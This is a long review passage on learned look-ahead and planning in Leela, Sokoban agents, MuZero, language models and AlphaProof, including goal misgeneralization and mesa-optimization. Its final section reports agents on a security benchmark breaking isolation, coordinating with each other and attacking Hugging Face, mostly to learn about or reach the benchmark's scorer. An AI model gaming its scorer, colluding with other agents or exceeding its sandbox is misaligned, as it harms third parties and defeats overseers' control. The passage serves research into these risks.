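Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for such information in positions that are hard to solve by pattern recognition alone. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a known best line. They kept the puzzles that Leela's policy network solved but a much smaller network, with 390,000 parameters, did not. They also required the opponent's reply to be easy to predict, so that there was a definite line to look for. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

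In one example, White moves a knight to g6, where a Black pawn has to capture it, and White then mates by moving a rook to h4. The study counts each side's turn as one move, so the rook move is the third. If the network looks ahead, its activations on h4 should affect its choice of the knight move.

Jenner and colleagues tested this with activation patching, which replaces part of a network's internal state and measures the effect on its output. They made a small change to the board, such as adding a pawn, that spoiled the winning move but barely affected the smaller network's output. They ran Leela on the altered board and saved its activations. Then they ran it on the original board, but replaced the activations of one square in one layer with the saved ones. If the probability Leela assigned to the winning move fell sharply, that square held information the network needed.

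Unsurprisingly, the square with the altered piece mattered most in the early layers, and the landing square of the first move mattered most in the last layers. In the middle layers, however, the landing square of the third move became important. Patching it in layer 10 reduced the log odds of the winning move, ln(p / (1 − p)), by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching even the most influential square in each puzzle with none of these roles reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to lower 50% to about 37%.

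Patching shows that the network used information stored on that square, but not what the information was or how it reached the first move. To investigate how it got there, Jenner and colleagues examined the attention heads. One of them, head 12 in layer 12, often carried information from the landing square of the third move to that of the first. The strength of this connection is one of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network's attention heads. Setting it to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 connections together.

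Other heads connect squares according to how pieces move. Jenner and colleagues found 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. In puzzles that continued beyond the third move, they took the heads for the piece that makes that move and blocked them from carrying information out of its landing square. In the example above, this would mean blocking the rook heads at h4, so they could not pass on what a rook there would attack. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

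A probe, a small separate model trained to read a particular fact from the network's activations, was used to test whether the network represents the third move itself. Given the first move's landing square, the probe identified the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a network with random weights, so the probe was not solving the puzzles itself. A probe can find information that the network never uses, so the patching experiments are also needed to show that the network uses it.

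Together, the experiments are good evidence of learned look-ahead. The network represents a later move, carries that information to the square of the present move, and chooses worse moves when that connection is cut. But Jenner and colleagues selected 2.5% of the original puzzles as likely to require look-ahead, and the study doesn't show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary positions. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece. The effects were generally much weaker in the other 17%. The study also followed only the best line, so it didn't test whether the network compares that line with others.

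### Longer lines and alternative moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) applied the same methods to longer lines in the same network. Patching the landing square of the fifth move often affected the choice of the first. Patching that of the seventh move, the player's own fourth, had a small effect, and a probe for that move did only slightly better than one trained on a random network. These methods can therefore detect look-ahead of about seven moves at most.

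Head 12 in layer 12 responds when a piece lands on a square, the opponent captures there, and the player's next move lands on a different square. It does this for moves one to three and for moves three to five, which suggests that the network reuses a mechanism along a line. However, the head matters most in lines that end in checkmate, while another head matters more in lines that don't. The network seems to have several specialized mechanisms instead of one general procedure for looking ahead. Cruz says the experiments cannot settle whether this is planning or sophisticated pattern matching, and suggests testing the network on chess with slightly different rules.

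Cruz also tested whether the network considers alternative lines. From over four million puzzles, he selected about 600 in which the network gave two first moves a probability of at least 30% each and predicted a particular continuation after each. Patching the landing square of the third move in one line often raised the odds of the first move in the other. The network therefore represents later moves from more than one line and uses them to choose its move.

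This does not show that the network compares the lines internally. The probabilities of all moves must add up to 100%, so anything that lowers the score of B's first move raises the probability of A's. The network would produce the same result if it worked out each line separately and the two scores were combined only in the final formula that turns scores into probabilities. Cruz's examination of head 12 supports this explanation, because the head appeared to carry information within each line and not between them.

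Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) found similar evidence in a newer Leela network. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, they split the network's computation into many simpler components and traced which ones contributed to each candidate move. They report that the pathways for different moves run largely in parallel. In one position, White can give mate in one with the queen, but the network gave the mating move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. Lin and colleagues traced the mating move's lower probability to components that overweighted defensive considerations around a pawn on g2.

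### Correct moves that the network discards

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (since revised), found that this kind of error was common in the network Jenner and colleagues had studied. They used a version of the logit lens, which turns off the contributions of all layers after a chosen one and reads off the resulting move probabilities. Measured this way, the network gains most of its strength over the last three layers, where its tournament rating rises from 1,117 to 2,268.

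In many puzzles, the correct move is the most probable one in some middle layer but not after the last layer. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. With filters like those of the earlier study, they collected 8,648 of them, along with 23,601 puzzles that the network solved. In one forgotten puzzle, the player can force mate by sacrificing the queen on c8. This move has a 61.5% probability after layer 12, but the last layer reduces it to 28.7% and gives 63.7% to capturing on a7, which loses.

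Look-ahead seems to work in these puzzles too. Patching gave a similar pattern with somewhat smaller effects, and probes found the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues also tested whether the discarded solutions depended on look-ahead. They used puzzles that showed signs of look-ahead and in which the correct move still ranked first one layer before the end. Cutting the single connection in head 12 removed that move from first place in 29.9% of these puzzles, compared with 9.8% when they cut the head's other connections. Since the information may also travel by other routes, 29.9% is a minimum for the share of solutions that depended on look-ahead, but for most of these puzzles nobody has shown that look-ahead found the solution.

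About 87% of the forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, and in 68% the network favours a quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network had learned to favour safe play, meaning moves that protect its own king and pieces. To test this, they used the handmade evaluation terms from an old version of Stockfish to calculate how much the moves favoured at each layer would change king safety or the opponent's threats. The favoured moves became safer in the late layers.

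They then altered the activations in the second-to-last layer to make the network give less weight to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the share solved rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, with 519 puzzles gained and 129 lost. Random changes to the activations did much less. Weakening the preference for safety is therefore usually enough to restore the correct move. The experiment is weaker evidence that the preference specifically overrides look-ahead, because the same change also solved about a third of the puzzles that the network had not solved at any layer. Puzzles reward aggressive moves unusually often, so a general push towards aggression helps with them.

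Sandmann and colleagues ran the search from Leela's training procedure on the forgotten puzzles, and on average it gave 93.1% of its visits to the correct move. The network would have received the right target if these positions had occurred in training, so the training objective did not cause the errors. The preference for safety presumably works well in ordinary games and carries over to rare positions where it does harm.

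The complete engine mostly avoids the error. The table shows how often it played the correct first move in the forgotten puzzles as its search examined more positions, and how often it did so with priors from the second-to-last layer.

| Positions searched | Priors from the last layer | Priors from the second-to-last layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
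| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

The search succeeds because it runs the value network on the position after the sacrifice, where the win is usually clear. In the queen example, the value network estimates the player's chance of winning at 12.3% before the sacrifice and 100% after it. On the puzzles the network solves by itself, the last layer helps, because the previous layer's priors would give the right move only 76.7% of the time without search.

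### How close this comes to a mesa-optimizer

Leela's policy network represents some of the options that a mesa-optimizer would have to compare, since it contains information about later moves in one or two lines. Nobody has shown that it scores the ends of those lines by a common standard and picks the best. The scores it gives to the available moves are not evidence of an internal search, because a policy network that relies only on patterns also produces them. Jenner and colleagues don't claim to have found a mesa-optimizer, though they suggest Leela as a test bed for studying the risks of learned optimization.

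The value network's estimates are also evidence against a thorough internal search. If the network worked out each line and assumed that the player would choose the best one, its estimate for a position would be close to its estimate after the best move. In the forgotten puzzles, its average estimate of the chance of winning is 21.6% before the move and 75.6% after the correct move. The average of its estimates after all legal moves, weighted by the policy network's probabilities, is 23.0%, which is much closer to the estimate before the move. Even in the solved puzzles, the estimate before the move (63.0%) is closer to the weighted average (70.4%) than to the estimate after the correct move (88.6%). These figures cover only the value output, so the policy network could still compare a few lines in some positions.

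The discarded moves also make it harder to argue that the network has a single internal objective. A preference for safe moves can conflict with a look-ahead that finds sacrifices, and the outcome varies between positions. Describing the network as wanting to win safely would identify only a behavioral objective, and the same description would fit a collection of competing habits.

The Leela studies show that a network trained with a hard-coded search can still learn to look ahead. They don't show whether the search makes look-ahead more or less likely, because no study compared Leela with a similar network trained without search. The network that Ruoss and colleagues trained can't serve as a control because its training data came from Stockfish's search. Agents that learn the puzzle game Sokoban without any built-in search are closer to a control, but they differ from Leela in many other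 ways.

### A test for a represented objective

To show that the network has an objective, researchers would have to find a quantity inside it that measures how good the final position of each line is. They could collect positions with two plausible lines, as Cruz did, but vary the kind of gain. In one position, line A might give mate and line B win a rook. In another, A might promote a pawn and B force a draw. They could then train a probe to read the value of each line's final position from the middle layers, and test it on kinds of gain absent from its training data. If the probe worked only for mates, it would be detecting mates rather than a general measure of value.

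Next, they would swap the two values inside the network without changing its information about the moves themselves. If the network chooses between lines by comparing these values, it should switch to the first move of the other line, and the same swap should work for every kind of gain. The values would have to be in the middle layers and belong to the ends of the lines, because swapping the final scores of the two first moves would change the choice in any policy network.

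Researchers could test whether the objective is winning or material by using positions in which one line wins the opponent's queen but allows mate, while a quieter line wins the game. The internal value should be higher for the first line if it tracks material, and higher for the second if it tracks winning. As a further check, they could reverse the value everywhere. A network that searches for lines with a high value should then become good at finding forced losses, whereas one that relies on habits would probably just play badly. A failure to find forced losses would be harder to interpret, because such a large change could disrupt the network.

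None of the Leela studies described here reports this experiment. Cruz's patching of alternative lines comes close, but it replaces everything stored on a square, including information about which moves are possible there. Sandmann and colleagues changed the network's choices by altering a preference, but they applied the same change to all 64 squares and measured safety one move ahead, so their experiment doesn't isolate how the network values the end of a line. Some of the components that Lin and colleagues extracted are active when the network rates the current position as clearly winning or losing, but this experiment would require similar components for positions that haven't been reached yet.

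## Planning and goals learned by model-free agents

Leela learned to look ahead while a hard-coded search produced its training targets. Researchers studying what networks learn without a supplied search have mostly used Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four target squares in a small walled grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so a single push into a corner can make a level unsolvable.

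### An agent that benefits from extra time

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced a model-free agent for such puzzles called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM). Its network is recurrent, meaning it carries an internal state from one step to the next. This state has the same grid layout as the level, with 32 numbers per square in each layer. The most studied version has three layers and runs through them three times before every move.

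The designers gave DRC no model of Sokoban and no search algorithm. They trained it with an actor-critic method, in which one output of the network (the actor) is the policy and another (the critic) estimates the return. The agent gets 10 points for solving a level, 1 for pushing a box onto a target and −1 for pushing one off, and it loses a small amount for each step.

After a billion training steps, DRC solved 99% of levels it had not seen before. In the same comparison, two networks with planning built into their structure solved fewer levels, with 84% for I2A, which simulates future steps, and 57% for ATreeC, a close relative of TreeQN. When DRC was trained with four boxes and tested with seven, its performance fell by only 3.5%.

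Guez and colleagues then forced trained agents to stand still for up to ten steps at the start of each level. This helped DRC solve about 5% more medium-difficulty levels, while a simpler recurrent network gained nothing. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) repeated the training and found that the benefit appeared within the first 70 million training steps, then kept growing on hard levels but shrank on medium ones, perhaps because the agent no longer needed the extra time on them.

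Guez and colleagues chose to define planning by its effects on behaviour, so these results do not show whether the network represents future moves or has learned some other procedure that improves with repetition.

### Plans in the network's activations

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined the internals of a DRC agent. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and chooses its actions accordingly.

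They trained probes to predict, for each square of the grid, the direction (if any) from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction (if any) in which the agent will next push a box off it. The probes used only the 32 numbers that one layer stores for that square, yet they did far better than probes given the picture of the level. Adding the numbers for neighbouring squares hardly helped, so the network seems to store each part of its plan at the square it concerns.

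When the answers are drawn as arrows on the level, they usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. These routes grow while the network runs, with several parts extending at a time, some forward from a box and others backward from a target. This resembles a parallel bidirectional search, which works from both ends until the halves meet. In some levels the network first forms a short route, then replaces it with a longer one because the first is blocked. This looks like evaluation, but Bush and colleagues show it in selected examples and call the analysis qualitative.

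Extra time improves the agent's plans. When the researchers held the agent still for five steps, the network ran through its layers 15 more times, and over those passes the probes predicted the agent's later behavior more accurately.

To test whether the plans affect behaviour, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long route to the boxes, and another 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route. The researchers added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares of the short route, and the pattern for the desired direction to the start of the long one. They counted an intervention as successful if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

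| Intervention | Success, by layer | Success with random patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's route | 90–99% | 28–34% |
| Box's route | 56–81% | 4–32% |

After an intervention, the agent's plans also showed the new route. This establishes more than the patching experiments on Leela did, because the researchers wrote a particular plan into the network and the agent carried it out over a whole level.

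Bush and colleagues also saved a copy of the network every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. The better the probes could decode plans from a copy, the more additional levels that copy solved when given five steps to think. This correlation is weak evidence by itself, because training improves many abilities at once, but it is consistent with the results of the interventions.

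They also report evidence of planning in a ResNet agent. This weakens the case for Byrnes's doubt about such networks, but it doesn't show that AlphaZero's ResNet plans.

### How the network builds and drops a plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced much of this process to individual weights. Each of the network's three layers stores 32 numbers, called channels, for every square. They found that 59 of the 96 channels store planned paths. If a "box right" channel is strongly active at a square, the network plans to push a box right from there. Erasing what these path channels had stored from the previous step reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%.

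Suppose a box has to move two squares down and two to the right. The network first activates a few squares next to the box and next to the target. Kernels, small blocks of weights that update each square from its neighbours, then extend these path segments one square at a time. The kernels that continue a path straight are stronger than those that turn it, so a path turns mainly when it can't continue straight.

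Walls produce negative activations. When a path runs into a wall, the same kernels carry the negative values back along the path and erase its last few squares, until another direction becomes stronger at an earlier junction. If two routes remain, the channels for different directions suppress each other at the square where the routes split, and only the stronger one stays active. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the connections that cause this suppression in a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active.

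The kernels contain part of a model of Sokoban, since they encode which square a push leads to, although the network was never trained to predict this. Four other separately trained networks developed similar channels and kernels. The researchers also used their account to improve the agent. Paths faded out on large levels, so they strengthened the relevant weights by 20%, and a network trained on 10×10 grids then solved a 40×40 level that it had previously failed to solve.

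The account doesn't explain when the agent switches from one box to another, or why a trivial change to an obstacle sometimes changes the plan.

### Does the planner have an objective?

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the DRC agent is a mesa-optimizer. In their view, the activations of the path channels act as a learned value function in which targets contribute positive values, obstacles contribute negative ones, and the path with the stronger activation is selected.

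The part of this claim about search is well supported. The network builds alternative routes, abandons those that fail, and chooses among the rest by comparing a quantity it computes for each. Researchers have not found all of these steps in Leela.

The objective is harder to identify. Every step costs the agent reward, so a value function learned from the reward should rate a long path below a short one. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this in a level with one route of 13 squares and another of 7. They set the network's starting activations so that each route lacked two squares. The network completed both routes and chose the longer one. When the long route lacked three squares and the short route lacked two, the network chose the short one.

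Activation strength therefore doesn't measure route length. The agent normally takes short routes because paths grow at a limited speed and the shorter one tends to connect first. An observer could correctly describe the agent's behavioral objective as including a preference for short routes, but that preference comes from the timing of the search. The activations seem to track whether a route connects a box to a target without hitting anything, which is closer to checking that a plan works than to scoring how good its result would be.

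Bush and colleagues used probes to detect plans but didn't look for a separate objective. Taufeeque and colleagues found something that ranks plans, but they also left identifying a model's goal to later research. Whether DRC counts as a mesa-optimizer therefore depends on whether a preference for routes that connect is enough of an objective. An informative experiment would be to mark an empty square as a target in the eight channels that mainly mark target positions. If the agent pushed a box onto that square, researchers would know that the network reads the destination of its plans from those channels.

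### The same puzzle with a hard-coded planner

MuZero solved 97% of Sokoban levels in experiments by Hamrick and colleagues. DRC has solved 99%, so both designs can master the puzzle, but their training conditions differed too much to rank them by these scores. MuZero's planner is in its hard-coded search algorithm, whereas DRC's is in the weights it learned during training.

| What the planner needs | MuZero | DRC |
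|---|---|---|
| Record of the plans considered | Search tree, in code | Path channels, found in the activations |
| Prediction of what a move does | Dynamics function, learned | Extension kernels, learned |
| Rule for what to explore next | PUCT, in code | Straight on, then turn if blocked, learned |
| Rule for choosing | Visit counts, in code | Mutual suppression of paths, learned |
| Estimate of the return | Value output, which the search uses | Critic output, used only in training |

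A programmer could have read MuZero's planning procedure on the day of its release, whereas the first direct evidence of DRC's internal plans came in 2025, six years after Guez and colleagues published the agent.

The last row matters most for locating a goal. In MuZero, changing the value output changes which moves the search prefers. DRC uses its critic only to train the actor, so deleting the critic after training wouldn't change any moves. Whatever ranks DRC's plans is elsewhere in the network.

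MuZero isn't transparent even though its code is readable, since Guei and colleagues needed a decoder to see which positions its search tree contained. The code also doesn't rule out further planning inside MuZero's network.

The planning found in DRC is more complete than Leela's look-ahead, as one would expect if built-in search reduces the pressure to learn planning. But DRC also has a memory and reuses its layers, which make planning easier to learn, and Sokoban has no opponent. A fair test would train the DRC network inside MuZero's search and check whether the path channels still appeared.

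### The agent that ran past the coin

In a new environment, an agent can keep its skills but earn little reward because it acts as if it were pursuing something other than the reward it was trained on. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) call this goal misgeneralization in their paper *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

The best-known example from Langosco and colleagues is CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Touching the coin earns 10 points, the only points available, and ends the level. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. After training, they placed the coin at random. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

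The reward was correct throughout, but "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in every training level, as reaching doors and reaching red things did in Hubinger and colleagues' maze. In a closely related maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time.

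Randomly placing the coin in 2% of the CoinRun training levels made the agent miss it far less often.

Langosco and colleagues also examined the actor and the critic separately. The critic gave high values to positions at the end of the level, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. When they made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the actor ran through it in all 114 cases in which it got that far. So the critic had learned to value the wall instead of the coin, while the actor had learned to move right.

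None of this requires planning, since a habit of running right would be enough. The agents were feedforward networks, without DRC's recurrent state, and Langosco and colleagues say that their work doesn't demonstrate mesa-optimization. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, a LessWrong post, describes a similar maze agent that usually missed its cheese. It reports that changing a single channel raised the share of mazes in which the agent found the cheese from 40% to 52%. This suggests that part of the error had an identifiable location, although most of the failures remained.

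### Would a hard-coded planner have found the coin?

If MuZero were trained on the same levels, with the coin always at the end, its search would choose moves using learned rewards, values and priors. The training levels don't determine what any of these would be if the coin were elsewhere.

The value output learns to predict the return, as Langosco and colleagues' critic did, and might well learn the same substitute. A planner that used their critic would probably have stopped at the permeable wall or turned back to it. Planning would have made the agent act consistently with the critic's estimates, but the agent would still have missed the coin.

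The reward output could still make the agent take the coin. Suppose a coin is right beside the agent and the end of the level is 60 steps further on. With MuZero's Atari discount of 0.997, a value output that expects 10 points at the end gives the current position a value of 10 · 0.997⁶⁰, or about 8.35. The reward output could have learned either of two rules that predict every training reward correctly. If it has learned that touching a coin scores 10, the search compares 10 points now with 8.35 for running on, and the agent takes the coin. If it has learned that reaching the end scores 10, the coin adds nothing and the agent runs past it.

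If the coin is instead ten steps behind the agent, the value output falls from 8.35 to about 8.10 on the way back, because each step leads away from the end. MuZero rescales the values in its tree, so even this small drop can make the search much less likely to turn round. The priors also make turning round less likely, since the agent rarely had a reason to go left in training. Hamrick and colleagues used 50 simulations per move for Atari, and a search of that size would be unlikely to follow ten improbable moves in a row and reach the reward.

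An AlphaZero-like planner whose simulator returns the true reward inside the search tree would do better only near the coin. The table assumes that the value output and the priors both favour the end of the level, but weakly enough that the search still tries the coin when the agent is next to it.

| Position of the coin | Reward from a simulator | Learned reward for touching the coin | Learned reward for reaching the end |
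|---|---|---|---|
| Next to the agent | Takes it | Takes it | Runs past |
| Beyond the reach of the search | Runs past | Runs past | Runs past |

So a hard-coded planner could also have made this error, though it would have avoided it where the search could reach the coin and the reward there was correct. MuZero has to learn its reward from the same ambiguous levels, so its predicted reward may be wrong even where the search reaches the coin. Varied training levels would probably help MuZero as they helped the model-free agent, because a level in which the agent reaches the wall and scores nothing exposes the error in both its reward and value predictions.

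No published experiment appears to test a MuZero-like agent for goal misgeneralization in this way. The nearest evidence comes from agents placed in new surroundings with an unchanged goal. When Hamrick and colleagues moved trained Minipacman agents to unfamiliar mazes, search with the learned model helped only slightly. Search with a perfect simulator helped somewhat more, but the agents still performed far worse than if they had been trained on those mazes. Hamrick and colleagues conclude that planning generalizes poorly when the value and policy outputs do. *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (2021) also studies generalization with MuZero, which it treats as a strong baseline with room for improvement. However, an agent can score poorly in a new level either because it lost its skill or because it kept the skill and pursued the wrong goal.

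The CoinRun experiment would distinguish these cases more easily in MuZero than it did in the model-free agent. Researchers could place a coin in the middle of a level and read off MuZero's predicted reward for touching the coin, its value estimates on either side of the coin, and its prior probability of moving towards the coin. They could then correct one output at a time and see which correction sent the agent to the coin.

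## Language models, which act without a built-in search or objective

MuZero has separate outputs for reward, value and move probabilities, so researchers can read or correct each one. A language model is a neural network with one kind of output, the probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word) given the text so far. To produce an answer, a short program samples a token from these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. This loop is hard-coded, but it doesn't compare the consequences of different answers or score them. By contrast, AlphaZero's hard-coded search compares values to choose every move, and its simulator scores any finished game that the search reaches.

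Developers first train a language model to predict text that people have written. Many then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the tokens of high-scoring answers more probable. After training, the model writes its answers without any scoring, much as the Sokoban agent DRC plays without its critic.

If the finished model has an aim, it must come from the weights, the instructions and other text the model receives, or reasoning the model has already written. A user might write "win this game", and the model might repeat the phrase in its reasoning. Anyone can then read the aim, as they could read Stockfish's scoring function. But no code makes the model act on the aim, and how much the phrase affects the next tokens depends on the weights.

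### Search in written reasoning

Suppose someone asks a language model for two whole numbers whose product is 84 and whose sum is 19. It might write that 6 and 14 add up to 20, which is too much, then try 7 and 12 and stop because they add up to 19. The model carries out this small search, with candidates, a test and a choice, entirely in the text it writes.

A language model can also get around the fixed depth that limits AlphaZero's network by writing. It runs through its layers again for every token and can use what it has already written as memory, so it can carry out a calculation with hundreds of dependent steps. Hubinger and colleagues expected this kind of memory to favour mesa-optimization.

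Reinforcement learning can strengthen such a search without specifying it. In a typical setup, the model writes several attempts at a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training raises the probability of everything written in the successful attempts. If attempts that test several candidates succeed more often, the model will test candidates more often. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) cites two models trained in this way, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1. Each doubling of the computing power used for training or for answering brought a similar gain in the models' results.

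People chose AlphaZero's PUCT rule and its averaging of values, but when a language model reasons in writing, training determines which candidates it considers, when it gives up on a line and what it accepts as a good result. A check on the final answer constrains that last criterion only loosely. If the checker compares each answer with a stored solution, and every stored solution is correct, a model that looks for the true answer earns the same reward as one that looks for whatever the checker will accept, like the two agents in the maze with red doors. The two models behave differently only if the checker makes mistakes or a model learns to influence it.

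A model that searches for acceptable answers in this way would have a mesa-objective. The written part of its search is much easier to observe than Leela's look-ahead. But a model can reach an answer within its layers and then write reasoning that leaves out what determined that answer.

### One network, with the search in code or in text

Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024), in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, compared search run outside a language model with search carried out inside it. They trained a 2.7-billion-parameter language model on text records of chess, Chess960 (chess with shuffled starting positions), Hex and Connect Four. Given a chess position, the model lists legal moves with an estimated chance of winning for each. It learned these estimates from Stockfish's evaluations. It can also write out the position that follows a move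 and recognize when a game is over.

For external search, the researchers put this network inside an MCTS program modelled on AlphaZero's. As in MuZero, the program has no simulator for chess, so the network supplies the new positions, the legal moves and the results of games that end in the tree. If the program cannot interpret the network's text, it gives that node a value of minus infinity and avoids it.

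The network learned internal search through further training on written-out search trees. Each example follows the most promising moves, estimates the values of the resulting positions, carries those values back by minimax and ends with a chosen move. The network then writes such a tree by itself in a single response, and the prompt sets the tree's width and depth. In one position, the network initially valued a move to d6 most highly. After writing out its three best moves one step further, it switched to a capture on g6, the only winning move.

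| Task | External search | Internal search |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating each move's chance of winning | Network | Network |
| Predicting the position after a move | Network | Network |
| Deciding which line to examine next | Code | Network, following the training examples |
| Carrying values back to the current position | Code | Network, following the training examples |
| Choosing the move | Code | Network, following the training examples |

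External search made the network considerably stronger at chess:

| Player | Estimated Elo |
|---|---|
| Network without search | 2,923 |
| External search, 100 simulations | 2,988 |
| External search, 500 simulations | 3,131 |
| External search, 2,000 simulations | 3,209 |
| Strongest Stockfish setting tested | 3,474 |

Between 100 and 2,000 simulations, each doubling added about 50 rating points on average. The ratings are rough because their scale comes from fast games, which the searching network is too slow to play.

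In internal search, the network also played better when it wrote out larger trees. But the largest tree tested followed four moves from each position to a depth of two, for at most 21 positions, so the experiment doesn't show how well internal search would work at the scale of 2,000 simulations. Schultz and colleagues stopped the internal-search games once one side had a decisive advantage, because the network sometimes moved its pieces aimlessly in won positions.

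The aimless moves result from the criterion the network learned. When many moves have a winning chance of nearly 100%, a search for the highest chance of winning does not favor the one that finishes the game. For the version without search, the researchers solved this by also training the network to predict the move that the chess engine would choose.

The comparison holds the network and most of its training constant, and both kinds of search rely on estimates that came from Stockfish. In external search, code enforces the rule for choosing a move by converting the values into one. In internal search, the network predicts the final move as text, so it could write a tree in which one move scores best and then name another. Training makes the network likely to follow the procedure (it wrote a tree of the requested shape in 99.6% of 5,980 positions), but no code forces it to.

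People designed this internal search, although they specified it through examples instead of code. The experiment shows that a language model can carry out a search in text and that this improves its play. It doesn't show what kind of search or criterion reinforcement learning would produce without such examples.

### AlphaProof and its fixed judge

Some systems combine a language model with a hard-coded search and objective. AlphaProof, DeepMind's theorem-proving program, does this with Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. A Lean proof is a sequence of tactics, small programs that each change what remains to be proved. DeepMind first trained AlphaProof's 3-billion-parameter network on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then on 300,000 steps from human-written proofs.

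At each stage of a proof, the network suggests several tactics and estimates how many more steps the proof needs. A tree search based on the one in AlphaZero chooses which suggestions to follow, and Lean applies them, as the simulator applies moves in chess. The reward is −1 for every tactic, so shorter proofs score higher.

Some tactics split a goal into parts that all need proof, and the score depends only on the longest part. A split into parts of 3 and 8 steps scores −8, while a split into parts of 5 and 6 steps scores −6, although both take 11 steps. Hubert and colleagues chose this rule because it encourages the program to divide problems evenly.

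AlphaProof trained on about 80 million formal problems, which another language model had translated from about a million problems in ordinary language. The network learned only from attempts in which the search found a proof or a disproof. By the end of training, AlphaProof solved about 30% of past International Mathematical Olympiad problems with 300 simulations, while earlier versions solved fewer even with far more search. As in AlphaZero, the network had learned to do some of what the search had done before.

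AlphaProof counts a proof as found only when Lean has verified it, which limits the effect of bad estimates. If its network's estimate for a line of proof is wrong, the search may take longer or fail, but it cannot accept an invalid proof. AlphaProof also doesn't have to commit to a step before the proof is complete. A Go program must play a move each turn, and KataGo lost games by acting on bad estimates.

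The designers still had to close loopholes in the proof checking. Lean lets users fill a gap in an unfinished proof with a placeholder called "sorry", so the program rejects any tactic whose result contains one. The program also uses a special axiom for bookkeeping that closes a goal without proof, and the designers restricted access to it to make the network less likely to use it. A separate final check accepts only proofs that use no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones.

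Lean can check only the formal statement it is given, so a proof of a mistranslated problem earns the same reward as any other proof of that length. Before the 2024 Olympiad, the translation system turned 60% of a sample of 50 Olympiad problems into correct Lean statements on the first attempt. Mistranslations did little harm in training, where a wrong translation is still a usable exercise, but they would have mattered in the competition, so experts translated those problems by hand. In July 2024, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, after two to three days of computing on each. AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, a program for geometry, together scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal.

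A system can have its results checked by a fixed external standard without using a hard-coded search. Kimina-Prover and DeepSeek-Prover-V2, two language models from 2025, write explanations in ordinary language between the steps of a formal proof, and the proof checker Lean can still check the result. On a set of undergraduate competition problems, Kimina-Prover solved 1.6% and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 5.3%, compared with 27.9% for AlphaProof with two minutes of search per problem on one specialized processor. The systems also differ in training data and computing power, so the gap doesn't measure the value of tree search.

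### The apparent motive in the Hugging Face incident

Most language-model agents work on tasks whose results can't be checked as strictly as Lean checks a proof. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a security benchmark in which each agent has to break into a target program through one specified weakness. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

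In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from AI. They had about 1,300 records of agents' actions and written reasoning. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released publicly.

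The main motive seems to have been to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues had AI systems classify the reasons that 100 agents gave during the hour when most agents joined the attack. An agent could have several reasons:

| Reason expressed | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
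| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The AI systems assigned each agent one primary motive. For about 60% of agents, it was understanding or gaining access to the scorer, and for about 30%, it was finding solutions or records. The investigators had no time to check these classifications in detail, and they found that the AI systems made mistakes elsewhere in the analysis.

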